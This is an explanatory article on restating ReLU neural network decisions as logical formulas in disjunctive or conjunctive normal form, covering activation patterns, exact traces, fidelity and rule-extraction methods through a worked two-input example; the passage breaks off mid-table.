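# Describing a neural network's decisions as logical formulas in conjunctive or disjunctive normal form

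## Normal forms and a network's yes/no decisions

An artificial neural network is a function built from many small arithmetic units called neurons. Training adjusts the neurons' numerical settings until the network's outputs fit a set of examples. A trained network may have millions of these settings, and nobody can tell by reading them why the network labeled one patient "high risk" and not another. Rule extraction is the attempt to restate what the network does as logical rules of the form IF these conditions hold THEN this output. *Rule-Extraction Methods From Feedforward Neural Networks* (El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado, 2023) dates the first method to 1988 and reviews 89 papers, whose methods mostly suit networks with few layers. The conditions in a rule can concern the network's inputs ("age > 50") or the neurons inside it ("neuron 3 is on"). A set of rules for one output amounts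 to an OR of ANDs, which logicians call disjunctive normal form. An AND of ORs is called conjunctive normal form.

### How a network computes

A feedforward network passes numbers in one direction, from an input layer through one or more hidden layers to an output layer. Each neuron multiplies the previous layer's outputs by its own weights, adds the products and a constant (the bias), and applies an activation function to the sum. A widely used one is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which returns the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. In a classifier, the output layer holds one score per class, and the network predicts the class with the highest score.

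A ReLU neuron therefore has two ways of behaving, and Gopinath, Converse and colleagues (2019), in *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks*, build their logic on that split: a neuron is on when its output is above zero and off when its output is exactly zero. Their running example is small enough to work through by hand. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, two hidden layers of two neurons each, and no biases. Call the neurons A and B in the first hidden layer, C and D in the next. For the input (1, −1) the computation runs like this:

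| Neuron | Weighted sum | Sum at (1, −1) | Output after ReLU | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | x₁ − x₂ | 2 | 2 | on |
| B | x₁ + x₂ | 0 | 0 | off |
| C | 0.5A − 0.2B | 1 | 1 | on |
| D | −0.5A + 0.1B | −1 | 0 | off |

The score for class 1 is C − D = 1 and the score for class 2 is D − C = −1, so the network predicts class 1. Gopinath and colleagues call the full list of states (A on, B off, C on, D off) the activation signature of the input. The signature omits the size of the outputs, so the input (0.1, −0.1) has the same signature even though A and C output only a tenth as much. Each state also corresponds to a condition on the inputs. For example, A is on exactly when x₁ > x₂, and B is on exactly when x₁ + x₂ > 0. The inputs that share a signature fill a single region of the input space.

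### The two normal forms

A *condition*, called a literal in logic texts, is one yes/no test or its negation. Conditions joined by AND make a *conjunction*, which is true only if all of them hold. Alternatives joined by OR make a *disjunction*, which is true if at least one holds. A formula in disjunctive normal form (DNF) is an OR of conjunctions and reads as a list of alternative ways to reach an output. A formula in conjunctive normal form (CNF) is an AND of disjunctions and reads as a list of requirements. The meaning of "term" varies between papers. *On converting CNF to DNF* (Miltersen, Radhakrishnan and Wegener, 2003) uses it for a whole conjunction, whereas *Efficient Decompositional Rule Extraction for Deep Neural Networks* (2021) uses it for a single condition such as x > v.

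Pammer, Fürnkranz and Sinnl (2026), in *Optimizing Sparse Boolean Rule Networks using Mixed Integer Linear Programming*, give this DNF as an example:

(f₁ AND f₂ AND f₆) OR (f₃ AND f₄) OR f₅

An input for which f₁, f₂, f₄ and f₆ hold satisfies the first conjunction, which makes the formula true. An input for which only f₁, f₃ and f₆ hold makes the formula false. It would satisfy one conjunction if f₂ also held, and another if f₄ did. A conjunction paired with the output it implies is called a *rule*.

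Decision trees show where such formulas come from. A decision tree is a series of yes/no tests in which each answer determines the next test, until a leaf supplies the label. Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano, in *Symbols and Neurons*, a 2026 review of 273 studies, illustrate a tree path with a patient whose cholesterol is above 240 and whose blood pressure is above 140, which leads to "high risk". Adding a low-risk leaf at each of the two tests completes a tree with three leaves:

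- cholesterol ≤ 240: low risk
- cholesterol > 240 AND blood pressure ≤ 140: low risk
- cholesterol > 240 AND blood pressure > 140: high risk

Every path is already a conjunction. Joining the low-risk paths with OR gives a DNF for "low risk":

(cholesterol ≤ 240) OR (cholesterol > 240 AND blood pressure ≤ 140)

*Tradeoffs for small-depth Frege proofs* (2021), a paper on the complexity of proofs, uses the same construction for decision trees in general. To get the CNF, start from the leaf with the other label. A patient is low risk by missing the high-risk leaf, which means failing at least one of its two conditions:

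(cholesterol ≤ 240 OR blood pressure ≤ 140)

That is a CNF with a single disjunction. Each leaf of the class yields one conjunction of the DNF, and each remaining leaf yields one disjunction of the CNF. So the number of conjunctions in the smallest DNF plus the number of disjunctions in the smallest CNF is at most the number of leaves in the tree. *Shrinkage of Decision Lists and DNF Formulas* (2020) gives this inequality for all Boolean functions.

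The two low-risk formulas are equivalent, but they read differently. For a patient with cholesterol of 250 and blood pressure of 130, the path includes "cholesterol > 240", which looks odd in an explanation of *low* risk. The condition is there only because the tree tested cholesterol along the way, and blood pressure alone would have determined the label. Readers can easily mistake the tests a model made for the reasons for its decision.

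### What a change of form can cost

Reading formulas off a tree is cheap. Turning one form into the other can be ruinous. Take n pairs of conditions and require at least one from each pair:

(a₁ OR b₁) AND (a₂ OR b₂) AND … AND (aₙ OR bₙ)

The CNF (a₁ OR b₁) AND ... AND (aₙ OR bₙ) has 2n conditions. Converting it to DNF requires distributing AND over OR, which means picking one condition from each pair in every possible way. Two pairs give four conjunctions: (a₁ AND a₂) OR (a₁ AND b₂) OR (b₁ AND a₂) OR (b₁ AND b₂). With n pairs there are 2ⁿ conjunctions, so for n = 10 the DNF has 1,024 conjunctions of ten conditions each, while the CNF has 20 conditions in all. In circuit design this formula is called the Achilles heel function, the name used in O'Reilly's *Boolean representation conversion*.

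When the n two-condition disjunctions share no variables, any equivalent DNF needs at least 2ⁿ conjunctions, as Miltersen and colleagues point out. Consider an input on which exactly one condition of each pair holds. Some conjunction of the DNF must be true on it, and that conjunction must contain the true condition from every pair. If it omitted one, making both conditions in that pair false would leave the conjunction true but make the original formula false. There are 2ⁿ such inputs, and each needs its own conjunction.

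In general, changing form can make a formula exponentially larger. Miltersen and colleagues prove that some CNFs over n variables, with size polynomial in n, need about 2^(n − c·n/log n) conjunctions as DNFs, for some constant c. No function needs more than 2^(n−1). The parity function, which is true when an odd number of its variables are true, reaches this maximum in both forms, so changing form does not make it smaller.

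A single neuron can cause the same problem. Suppose a neuron receives ten inputs that are each 0 or 1, with weights of 1 and a bias of −4.5. It is on exactly when at least five inputs are 1, and its DNF has 252 conjunctions, one for every choice of five inputs out of ten. El Mekkaoui and colleagues list a rule format, the M-of-N rule, that expresses such cases in one line, here as "at least 5 of these 10 conditions".

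*Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) describes Tseitin's transformation, which avoids the growth when converting to CNF. It adds new variables that stand for parts of the original formula, and this keeps the CNF proportional in size to the original. The result suits a program that only has to check whether the formula can be satisfied, but a human reader must still look up what each new variable means. Formulas about hidden neurons have a similar problem. "Neuron C is on" is short because it stands for many input conditions, and writing those conditions out can make the formula long again.

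### Traces, class formulas and substitute models

Work on logical explanation uses overlapping names for objects that differ in kind, and the small network above is enough to tell them apart. The *path trace* of one input is the conjunction of the neuron decisions made on it. For (1, −1) it is A on AND B off AND C on AND D off, and every input with those states gets class 1, because C − D is then positive. (In other networks a signature can include inputs of more than one class. The trace then needs a further condition that compares the output scores.)

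A *class formula* covers all the inputs that get a given output. Working through the weights shows that class 1 outscores class 2 under exactly two signatures, so the class formula is a DNF made of two traces:

(A on AND B off AND C on AND D off) OR (A on AND B on AND C on AND D off)

A *substitute model* is a simpler model that imitates the network. "Predict class 1 if x₁ > x₂" is a fair substitute here, but it is wrong at (1, 0.8), where the network scores class 2 higher (0.08, against −0.08 for class 1). Some disagreement with the network is normal for a substitute, so what matters is how much there is. If an exact trace or class formula disagrees with its network at all, there has been a mistake.

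Much of the rule-extraction literature is about rules that approximate a network. *Rule Extraction Algorithm for Deep Neural Networks* (Hailesilassie, 2016) quotes a 1996 definition by Mark Craven, under which the extracted description is one that is "comprehensible yet closely approximates the network's predictive behavior". *Explanation Methods in Deep Learning* (2018) adds that rules for one input or its neighbourhood are more faithful than rules for all inputs. This is plausible for approximations, since a local rule has to match the network on fewer inputs. It does not hold for exact formulas such as the class formula above, which matches the network's decision on every input.

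"Symbolic path trace" is a descriptive name, not a standard term. Gopinath and colleagues use the terms "activation signatures" and *decision patterns*, which fix the states of some neurons and leave the rest free. They compare these patterns with path constraints in program analysis, the conditions under which a program takes a particular route through its code. Stan and colleagues use "clause traces", "rule paths" and "decision paths". A related, older term is "rule trace", which meant the sequence of rules applied to a case in expert systems, the hand-written rule programs that preceded today's networks. Diederich (2008), in *Rule Extraction from Support Vector Machines*, warns that such a trace explains little when the rules are badly organised and have perhaps hundreds of premises each.

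### Fidelity, support and readability

*Fidelity* is the share of inputs on which the extracted formula and the network give the same output. For a network f, a formula g and a set D of inputs:

fidelity = (number of inputs x in D with g(x) = f(x)) ÷ (number of inputs in D)

Accuracy, unlike fidelity, compares outputs with the true labels. If a network is right on 90% of inputs and a substitute has 95% fidelity to it, the substitute's accuracy can be anywhere from 85% to 95%.

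Fidelity depends a good deal on the choice of D. Suppose a tie between the small network's scores counts as "not class 1". If inputs are spread evenly over a disc centred on zero, the substitute x₁ > x₂ has a fidelity of about 94%, since it errs only in a wedge of about 22 degrees out of 360. On inputs with x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0, its fidelity is 100%.

A formula can have high fidelity and still be useless, as a case study by Diederich shows. The model was a support vector machine, which is also hard to interpret, trained to detect an emotional tone in business news. A decision-tree learner was then trained to imitate its outputs on 120 articles, of which 8 were positive. The learner's error was 1.7% on the articles it had learned from, but 13.3% under cross-validation, which tests on articles held back from learning, and there it misclassified practically all the positive articles. A formula with no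 conditions that rejected every article would have agreed with the support vector machine on 112 of the 120 articles, or 93%, which is higher fidelity than the learned rules had under cross-validation.

*Support* is the number or share of inputs that satisfy a rule's conditions. In the disc example, the signature of (1, −1) has a support of 25%, and the other class 1 signature has about 19%. Support is lower in larger networks. Gopinath and colleagues note that a property built on a full signature may be satisfied by only the original input and a few close neighbours, so a correct rule can cover almost no inputs. Some inputs may satisfy no rule, and the method in *Efficient Decompositional Rule Extraction for Deep Neural Networks* gives those a default label.

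*Readability* is how well people can use a formula. Measuring it requires tests with people, so researchers usually count the rules and the conditions per rule instead, according to El Mekkaoui and colleagues. One rule set that Diederich rates highly, which imitates a classifier of authorship, has seven rules and 17 conditions, and uses nine of 200 available word features. Pammer and colleagues penalize every condition in the DNF during training. These counts depend heavily on the format allowed. For example, "at least 5 of 10 conditions hold" is one rule if the format allows counting, but 252 rules in plain DNF. Stan and colleagues add that readability also depends on grouping, naming and ties to the reader's own field. Even when the goal is only a short formula, extracting the smallest DNF from a trained feedforward network is computationally hard in the worst case, according to a 1996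 proof by Golea that Diederich cites.

### Methods that look inside and methods that do not

*Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules* (Andrews, Diederich and Tickle, 1995) proposed the taxonomy that the field still uses. It sorts methods by the form and quality of their rules, the computation needed to extract them, the methods' portability to other networks, and "translucency", meaning how much of the network's internals a method uses. Later surveys have mostly kept translucency.

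*Decompositional* methods examine each hidden and output neuron separately, look for combinations of incoming signals that suffice to switch it on, and chain the results together until only input conditions remain. In the small network, "A on AND B off" suffices for C to be on and D off, which gives class 1. Replacing the neurons by their tests then yields the rule IF x₁ > x₂ AND x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0 THEN class 1. According to Diederich, the search grows exponentially with the number of inputs to a neuron, and heuristics have to cut it short.

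*Pedagogical* methods use only a network's inputs and outputs. *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1995) introduced a well-known example, TREPAN, which queries a network and builds a decision tree from its outputs. Such methods work on networks of any depth, but they learn only from the queries they make, and they produce a substitute model. "Eclectic" methods combine decompositional and pedagogical techniques. Of the 14 algorithms that Hailesilassie tabulates, six are decompositional, six are pedagogical and two are eclectic. Only DeepRED, a decompositional algorithm, was built for networks with many hidden layers.

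Decompositional methods, which look inside the network, can still produce inexact formulas. El Mekkaoui and colleagues observe that these methods assume neurons with discrete outputs, and rounding an output that varies smoothly between 0 and 1 to yes or no loses information. With ReLU, the split into on and off is part of the function itself, and once every neuron's state is fixed, the network computes its scores from the input using only linear arithmetic.

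## The exact trace of one prediction

One forward pass (the ordinary computation of an output from an input) is enough to trace a prediction if each neuron's numerical value is stored with a formula for that value in terms of the original inputs. A neuron that is on passes its formula to the next layer, and a neuron that is off passes zero. Each neuron's state, on or off, can then be written as an inequality in the inputs.

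### From neuron states to inequalities

In the two-input network of Gopinath and colleagues, the input (1, −1) turns A on and leaves B off, so A passes on x₁ − x₂ and B passes on zero. C therefore receives 0.5(x₁ − x₂), and D receives −0.5(x₁ − x₂). C is on and D is off, so the whole trace in terms of the inputs is:

x₁ − x₂ > 0 AND x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0 AND 0.5(x₁ − x₂) > 0 AND −0.5(x₁ − x₂) ≤ 0

The last two inequalities follow from the first, which leaves:

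x₁ − x₂ > 0 AND x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0

The score for class 1 is C − D, or 0.5(x₁ − x₂), and the score for class 2 is its negative. The network therefore predicts class 1 wherever these two inequalities hold. These inputs form a wedge with its tip at zero, because the network has no biases, so multiplying an input by a positive number doesn't change any neuron's state. *Canonical activation patterns and ReLU pattern varieties* (2026) describes the regions of all such networks as cones.

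OpenBox, an early exact method from *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks* (2018), already removed redundant inequalities. It explains a prediction using the remaining inequalities, which define the region containing the input, and a linear classifier, which labels inputs in that region.

### Why the region is convex and the network linear inside it

A region is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. Gopinath and colleagues prove that a decision pattern's region is convex if, for each neuron in the pattern, the pattern also includes every neuron that feeds it, directly or through other layers. We call such a pattern *closed*. An activation signature is closed because it includes all the neurons.

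The proof goes layer by layer. A neuron in the first hidden layer computes a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant, so its state corresponds to a linear inequality in the inputs. If the sums of all the neurons feeding a deeper neuron in the pattern are linear expressions in the inputs, then so is the deeper neuron's sum, because each neuron feeding it contributes zero if it is off and its linear expression times a weight if it is on. The deeper neuron's state therefore also corresponds to a linear inequality. The points satisfying one linear inequality lie on one side of a flat boundary and form a convex set. The points satisfying all the inequalities form the intersection of these sets, which is also convex.

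If the pattern fixes every hidden neuron, the same substitution also works in the output layer. Each class score then becomes a single linear expression that holds for every input in the region.

The argument fails for patterns that are not closed. In the small network, C is off at (2, 1) and (−2, −2) but on at their midpoint (0, −0.5), so "C off" alone describes a region that is not convex. The constraint it places on the inputs depends on which first-layer units are on. With A on and B off, C receives 0.5x₁ − 0.5x₂, but with both on it receives 0.3x₁ − 0.7x₂.

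### Rebuilding a score with Re3

Barua, Ahmed and Begum (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of ReLU Neural Networks Through Piecewise-Affine Mapping*, turn this substitution into a short matrix calculation. Their method, ReLU Region Reasoning (Re3), runs the input through the network and notes a 1 for each neuron that is on and a 0 for each that is off. It puts these numbers on the diagonals of "mask" matrices and inserts the masks between the weight matrices. For two hidden layers without biases, the collapsed matrix is:

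M = W₃ S₂ W₂ S₁ W₁

Here W₁, W₂ and W₃ are the weight matrices, and S₁ and S₂ are the masks of the two hidden layers. (Biases pass through the same masks and add up to a constant.) For the input (1, −1), both masks have 1 and 0 on the diagonal, and the product is:

| | Weight on x₁ | Weight on x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Class 1 score | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Class 2 score | −0.5 | 0.5 |

Multiplying each entry in the first row of M by the matching input feature gives that feature's contribution to the class 1 score. Here x₁ and x₂ each contribute 0.5, which adds up to the score of 1 from the forward pass. M also gives the exact scores for other inputs in the same region. For example, lowering x₂ to −2 raises the score to 1.5. Raising x₂ to 0 turns B on, which moves the input out of the region, and M then gives 0.5 while the network computes 0.3.

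Barua and colleagues tested Re3 on five tabular data sets, using networks with one to three hidden layers and at most 16 neurons per layer. Re3 reproduced individual predictions without error. The algebra guarantees this, so the result mainly confirms that the code is correct.

They also compared Re3 with LIME and SHAP, two popular methods that estimate how much each feature matters without looking inside the network. Each method explained 15 test samples in 50 runs with different random seeds. On Spambase, a set of 4,601 emails described by 57 features, the average correlation between runs' feature rankings was only 0.09 for LIME, compared with 0.51 for SHAP and 1.00 for Re3. Re3 has no random step, so its score was guaranteed, and the more informative result is how unstable the two sampling methods were on this data.

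The contributions explain the score for a given region, but they don't show how the features determine that region. M is valid only while x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0, and this condition does not appear in M, so a full explanation needs the inequalities as well as the matrix.

### The same formula in program analysis

The path constraints that Gopinath and colleagues liken to decision patterns come from symbolic execution, which runs a program on symbols instead of concrete values. According to *Constraint Solving with Deep Learning for Symbolic Execution* (2020), the constraints for one route accumulate into a *path condition*, which grows more complex as the route gets longer. When the program reaches a test such as "if c", the path condition gains "AND c" on one branch and "AND NOT c" on the other. A solver, which checks whether a set of constraints can all be true at once, rules out the routes that no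 input can take.

ReLU gives a neural network implicit branches. *Symbolic Execution for Deep Neural Networks* (Gopinath, Wang and colleagues, 2018) translates a network into a program in which each neuron becomes an if-statement that tests whether its weighted sum is above zero. Following an input through this program produces one inequality per neuron. For the input (1, −1), the path condition starts as "true", gains x₁ − x₂ > 0 at neuron A and x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0 at neuron B, and ends as the four-part conjunction above.

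The analogy is limited because a branch in most programs can skip code, so different inputs meet different tests. A feedforward network computes every neuron on every input, so every full trace has one condition per neuron, whether the input is easy or hard. An earlier neuron's state affects how later conditions depend on the input variables, but not which neurons the trace includes.

### Dropping neurons the prediction does not need

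Many of the conditions in a full trace may be unnecessary for the prediction. Finding the closed pattern with the fewest neurons could mean checking a number of patterns that grows exponentially with the number of neurons. Gopinath and colleagues use a greedy algorithm instead, with a solver called Reluplex that can prove statements about ReLU networks. It proceeds as follows:

1. Take the activation signature of the input and ask the solver whether every input with that signature gets the same class. If not, add the condition that this class has the highest score, and stop.
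2. Otherwise, drop all the neurons in the last hidden layer and ask whether the class still follows. If it does, drop the layer before it as well, and continue backwards until the class no longer follows.
3. Restore the layer whose removal broke the guarantee. Try dropping its neurons one at a time, and leave out each neuron that the guarantee does not need.

For (1, −1), with the requirement that class 1 must score strictly higher than class 2, the calls to the solver are:

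| Call | Pattern tested | Does class 1 always follow? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A on, B off, C on, D off | Yes |
| 2 | A on, B off | Yes |
| 3 | no conditions | No: (0, 1) gets class 2 |
| 4 | B off | No: at (−1, 0) the scores tie at zero |
| 5 | A on | No: (4, 3) gets class 2 |

The algorithm returns "A on AND B off". This pattern is minimal, meaning that no closed part of it guarantees the class, though another minimal pattern could be smaller. Gopinath and colleagues bound the number of calls by n + m, where n is the number of layers and m is the largest number of neurons in a layer. They count the input and output layers for this network, so the bound is 4 + 2 = 6. The run used five calls.

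The shorter pattern covers exactly the same inputs as the full signature here, because the states of C and D follow from those of A and B. In larger networks, coverage varies a great deal, even between patterns of the same length. Gopinath and colleagues ran the algorithm on a network with ten layers of ten neurons, trained on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits with 60,000 training images. One pattern for the digit 6 included only the ten neurons of the first layer and one neuron of the second, and it covered 3,904 images. A pattern for the digit 2 included the same eleven neurons but covered four images. One pattern for the digit 9 included all 100 neurons and covered a single image.

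The bound limits the number of calls to the solver, but each call can be very slow. In *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications*, Geng, Wang and colleagues (2024) faced this problem on a larger MNIST network with four layers of 256 neurons. They shortened patterns for whole classes, starting from the neuron states that at least 99% of a digit's images shared. For the digit 0, trying to remove the neurons one by one took 751 calls and cut the pattern from 751 neurons to 480. The share of unseen images of 0 that satisfied the pattern rose from 71.5% to 98.8%. Removing random groups of neurons took only 33 calls but left 532 neurons, and 93.0% of the unseen images satisfied that pattern.

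These patterns need not be closed, so their regions may not be convex. A conjunction of 480 neuron states is also too long for a person to read, even after a solver has removed everything it can. No solver could check the patterns for VGG-19, an image classifier with 8,192 neurons in the layers that Geng and colleagues studied, so they could only estimate which neurons mattered.

### Following only some of the neurons

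Another way to shorten the account is to keep only the neurons that contribute most to the predicted class. *Pathwise Explanation of ReLU Neural Networks* (Lim, Jo and colleagues, 2024) defines a path as a connected set of hidden neurons and calls it activated when all of them are on. In a network without biases, the score is the sum of contributions from the activated paths that have one neuron in each hidden layer. Each contribution is the input multiplied by all the weights along the path.

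The input (1, 0) turns A, B and C on. The path through A and C adds 0.5(x₁ − x₂) = 0.5 to the class 1 score, and the path through B and C adds −0.2(x₁ + x₂) = −0.2, for a total of 0.3. The algorithm of Lim and colleagues works backwards from the output. In each layer, it rates every neuron by how far it favours the target class over the others and keeps those rated above one divided by the number of classes, up to a chosen maximum per layer. With two classes, the threshold is 0.5. C is rated 0.65 and A 0.73, so they form the path. The algorithm drops B, which is rated 0.40, and D, which is off and rated exactly 0.5, because neither is above the threshold.

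The resulting explanation is 0.5(x₁ − x₂), while the network's actual score near this input is 0.3x₁ − 0.7x₂. Lim and colleagues consider this difference an advantage. They argue that a linear model using all the active neurons mixes evidence for and against the class, which makes the explanation inconsistent. But B lowered the score, so the evidence against the class was part of the computation. A path is therefore better understood as a selection of supporting evidence than as a shorter trace. The algorithm also doesn't check that the neurons it keeps are enough to guarantee the prediction, whereas the greedy method uses a solver to check this.

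They tested whether paths point to the right pixels. An insertion test adds pixels in the order the explanation ranks them, and a good ranking makes the model's performance rise early, which gives a high score. A deletion test removes pixels in the same order, and lower scores are better. The natural comparison is the linear model for the whole region, the approach of *Unwrapping The Black Box of Deep ReLU Networks* (2020). Multiplying the linear model's weights by the pixel values gives the same ranking as a standard method called Input×Gradient. The first two networks below classified photographs from ten classes, and the third classified CIFAR-10, a set of low-resolution images.

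| Network | Insertion: path | Insertion: whole region | Deletion: path | Deletion: whole region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0.936 | 0.883 | 0.179 | 0.215 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.805 | 0.689 | 0.179 | 0.180 |
| CIFAR-10 network | 0.833 | 0.742 | 0.239 | 0.142 |

Paths had the best insertion score of the seven methods on every network. They never had the best deletion score, and on CIFAR-10 the whole-region model did much better. So leaving neurons out seems to help find pixels that support a class, but not reliably those the prediction depends on.

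In examples from Lim and colleagues, one path for a photograph of a fox highlighted the eyes and another highlighted an ear. When the network labeled a mantis "prison", the path for "prison" highlighted a background resembling bars. This plausibly explains the error, though the network might have made it for other reasons too.

### How much a trace explains

An exact trace may cover very few other inputs. Barua and colleagues measured this by counting the regions their data occupied. In a diabetes survey, a network with one hidden layer of eight neurons put 67% of the test respondents in a single region. With three hidden layers, the fullest region held 5%. On Spambase, the three-layer network spread its training emails over 1,981 regions, fewer than two emails per region on average. The test emails fell into 507 regions, 235 of which had contained no training emails. On MNIST, networks given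 raw pixels had between 9,921 and 9,996 regions, nearly one per image.

At that point a trace describes little more than one image. *REALM* (2026) also suggests that the exact regions may be too fine-grained to interpret, and merges them into a few larger ones in which the network is only approximately linear. Each merged region covers more inputs, but its formula is no longer exact.

The conditions can also be hard to read. "x₁ > x₂" is easy to read with two features, but an MNIST image has 784 pixels, and each inequality can have a different weight for each pixel. The full trace of the ten-layer network above has 100 such inequalities, with up to 78,400 weights in all. None of these inequalities is a test like "this pixel is dark", because each pixel's effect depends on all the others.

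Gopinath and colleagues deal with this by fitting a box inside the region, which gives each feature its own range. In the small network, one such box around (1, −1) is:

0 ≤ x₁ ≤ 1 AND −2 ≤ x₂ ≤ −1

Every input in the box gets class 1, and a reader can check each feature separately. However, the box leaves out some inputs that satisfy the trace, such as (2, −3). For images, the researchers display the box as two pictures, one with every pixel at its minimum and one with every pixel at its maximum. They did this for a handwritten 1 that the network had mistaken for a 2. The box contained many more images with the same error, which a developer could study or use for retraining.

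A conjunction also loses the order of the decisions. "P AND Q" means the same as "Q AND P", but in a network the later conditions depend on the earlier ones. C's inequality is 0.5x₁ − 0.5x₂ > 0 only because B was off, and nothing in the list of inequalities shows that dependence. Labelling each condition with its neuron preserves the order of the layers. (Neurons within one layer do not depend on each other, so they have no order to lose.)

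Simplifying the formula removes even the labels. *Towards Rigorous Understanding of Neural Networks via Semantics-preserving Transformations* (2023) follows the input (1, 0) through a network with two hidden neurons. After the first neuron, which is on, the path condition is x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0. After the second, which is off, it becomes x₁ − x₂ > 0. The final formula is correct, but it doesn't show that the network made two decisions. In the worked example, shortening the trace to "A on AND B off" removes the whole second layer, where C and D produced the scores that determined the class.

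## Joining the traces of all inputs into one formula

Every input to a ReLU network has exactly one activation signature, so the regions of different signatures never overlap. The formula for a class therefore joins with OR the traces of all signatures produced by at least one input that the network assigns to that class. If a region also contains inputs assigned to other classes, the formula adds the score condition to that region's trace.

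The formula is an exact DNF, true for exactly the inputs that the network assigns to the class. Each of these inputs satisfies its own trace, which is on the list. An input assigned to another class could satisfy only its own trace, but that trace is either missing from the list or has a score condition that the input fails. No input satisfies two of the conjunctions, so their supports add up to the share of inputs assigned to the class.

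### The two-input network, completed

The network of Gopinath and colleagues has four hidden neurons and therefore 16 conceivable on/off patterns. Write u for x₁ − x₂ and v for x₁ + x₂. A is on when u > 0 and B is on when v > 0, and all four combinations occur because u and v can take any pair of values. Working forward from each combination gives six patterns:

| A | B | C | D | Inputs | Outcome |
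|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | off | off | u ≤ 0, v ≤ 0 | tie |
| on | off | on | off | u > 0, v ≤ 0 | class 1 |
| off | on | off | on | u ≤ 0, v > 0 | class 2 |
| on | on | on | off | v > 0, u > 0.4v | class 1 |
| on | on | off | off | v > 0, 0.2v ≤ u ≤ 0.4v | tie |
| on | on | off | on | v > 0, 0 < u < 0.2v | class 2 |

The last three rows come from the weights of C and D. With A and B both on, C receives 0.5u − 0.2v, which is positive when u > 0.4v. D receives −0.5u + 0.1v, which is positive when u < 0.2v. These conditions cannot both hold when v is positive, so C and D are never on together.

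The two class 1 rows give the DNF:

(u > 0 AND v ≤ 0) OR (u > 0 AND v > 0 AND u > 0.4v)

In the first conjunction, u is positive and 0.4v is not, so u > 0.4v holds anyway and can be added. The two conjunctions then differ only in the sign of v, which drops out. In the original variables, what remains is:

(x₁ − x₂ > 0) AND (x₁ − x₂ > 0.4(x₁ + x₂))

This formula is both a DNF with one conjunction and a CNF with two disjunctions of one condition each. It is true at (1, −1), where the two sides of the second inequality are 2 and 0, and false at (1, 0.8), where they are 0.2 and 0.72.

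As with the cholesterol tree, the general route to a CNF starts from the inputs that do *not* get the class. Here they fill four rows of the table. The two rows with A off combine into u ≤ 0, and the other two combine into u > 0 AND v > 0 AND u ≤ 0.4v. Negating an OR of conjunctions turns every AND into OR, every OR into AND, and every condition into its opposite:

(u > 0) AND (u ≤ 0 OR v ≤ 0 OR u > 0.4v)

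The first requirement rules out u ≤ 0 in the second. If v ≤ 0, then u > 0 implies u > 0.4v, so we are left with the same two conditions as before. Without such simplification, the CNF for one digit in a ten-digit classifier has a disjunction for every trace of the other nine digits.

The formula depends on how the classifier breaks ties. The two tie regions cover about 28% of a disc centred on zero, and a classifier in use has to output a class there. *Exact and Cost-Effective Automated Transformation of Neural Network Controllers* (Chang, Dahlin and colleagues, 2023) assumes a fixed tie-breaking rule. If ties go to the lower-numbered class, class 1 includes every input outside class 2's region, and its formula becomes v ≤ 0 OR u ≥ 0.2v.

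### How many traces there are

A network with n ReLU neurons has 2ⁿ conceivable patterns, but usually far fewer are *feasible*, meaning that some input produces them.

One reason is geometric. With two inputs, each first-layer neuron draws a line across the plane. A new line crosses each of the k existing lines at most once, so it splits at most k + 1 regions in two. Ten neurons therefore make at most 1 + (1 + 2 + … + 10) = 56 regions, compared with 1,024 conceivable patterns. This limit weakens as the number of inputs grows. When a first layer has no more neurons than inputs, all its patterns can be feasible, and an MNIST image has 784 inputs.

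Deeper layers lose patterns for another reason. Villani and McBurney (2023) point out in *Unwrapping All ReLU Networks* that whether a pattern's region is empty depends on the earlier layers. In the small network, C and D have three possible pairs of states when A and B are both on, and only one for each of the other three combinations of A and B, so there are 1 + 1 + 1 + 3 = 6 possible patterns.

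The weights can also make some activation patterns impossible. *Introduction to Symbolic Execution of Neural Networks* (Schlüter and Nolte, 2022) gives an example whose first layer computes x₁ + 2x₂, x₁ − 2x₂ and the negatives of both. A sum and its negative cannot both be positive, so unless one of the sums is zero, only four of the layer's 16 patterns are possible.

Chang and colleagues prove more generally that the exact tree grows only polynomially with the width of the hidden layers when the numbers of inputs, outputs and layers are fixed. The degree of the polynomial is roughly the number of inputs times the number of hidden layers, so this guarantee is useful for a controller with two or four inputs but hardly limits the tree's size for an image with 784 pixels.

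### One neuron test per level

A decision tree avoids writing out each trace separately, because traces that start with the same neuron states share the first part of their path. For the small network, a tree with one level per neuron has 15 tests and 16 leaves. Removing the impossible branches leaves five tests and six leaves:

- A off
  - B off: tie
  - B on: class 2
- A on
  - B off: class 1
  - B on
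    - C on: class 1
    - C off
      - D off: tie
      - D on: class 2

Villani and McBurney prove that every feedforward ReLU network has an exact tree of this kind, with a linear function at each leaf. They think such a tree makes the network's global behaviour fully comprehensible. That seems too strong, since they also call finding and storing all the regions a challenge.

*Towards Interpretable ANNs* (Nguyen, Kasmarik and Abbass, 2020) implements this approach directly in an algorithm called the Exact-Convertible Decision Tree (EC-DT). The algorithm expresses every test as an inequality in the original inputs, using the same substitution as for a single trace. Finally, it writes each leaf as a rule and deletes any rule whose inequalities contradict one another.

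Nguyen and colleagues tested EC-DT on 20 tasks, using networks with two hidden layers of five neurons. Its fidelity was 100% on all of them, as the construction guarantees, so it is more informative to compare EC-DT with C5, a standard decision-tree learner that imitated the same networks from their outputs. The circle task below asks whether a point lies outside a circle, and in the shepherding task a network steers a simulated sheepdog. The figures are averages over many trained networks or extracted trees.

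| Task | C5 fidelity | C5 rules | Conditions per C5 rule | EC-DT rules | Conditions per EC-DT rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 97.5% | 38.7 | 1.9 | 13.4 | 11.0 |
| Room occupancy | 99.95% | 2.5 | 1.2 | 13.5 | 11.0 |
| Shepherding (driving) | 92.7% | 1,098 | 5.3 | 282 | 9.0 |

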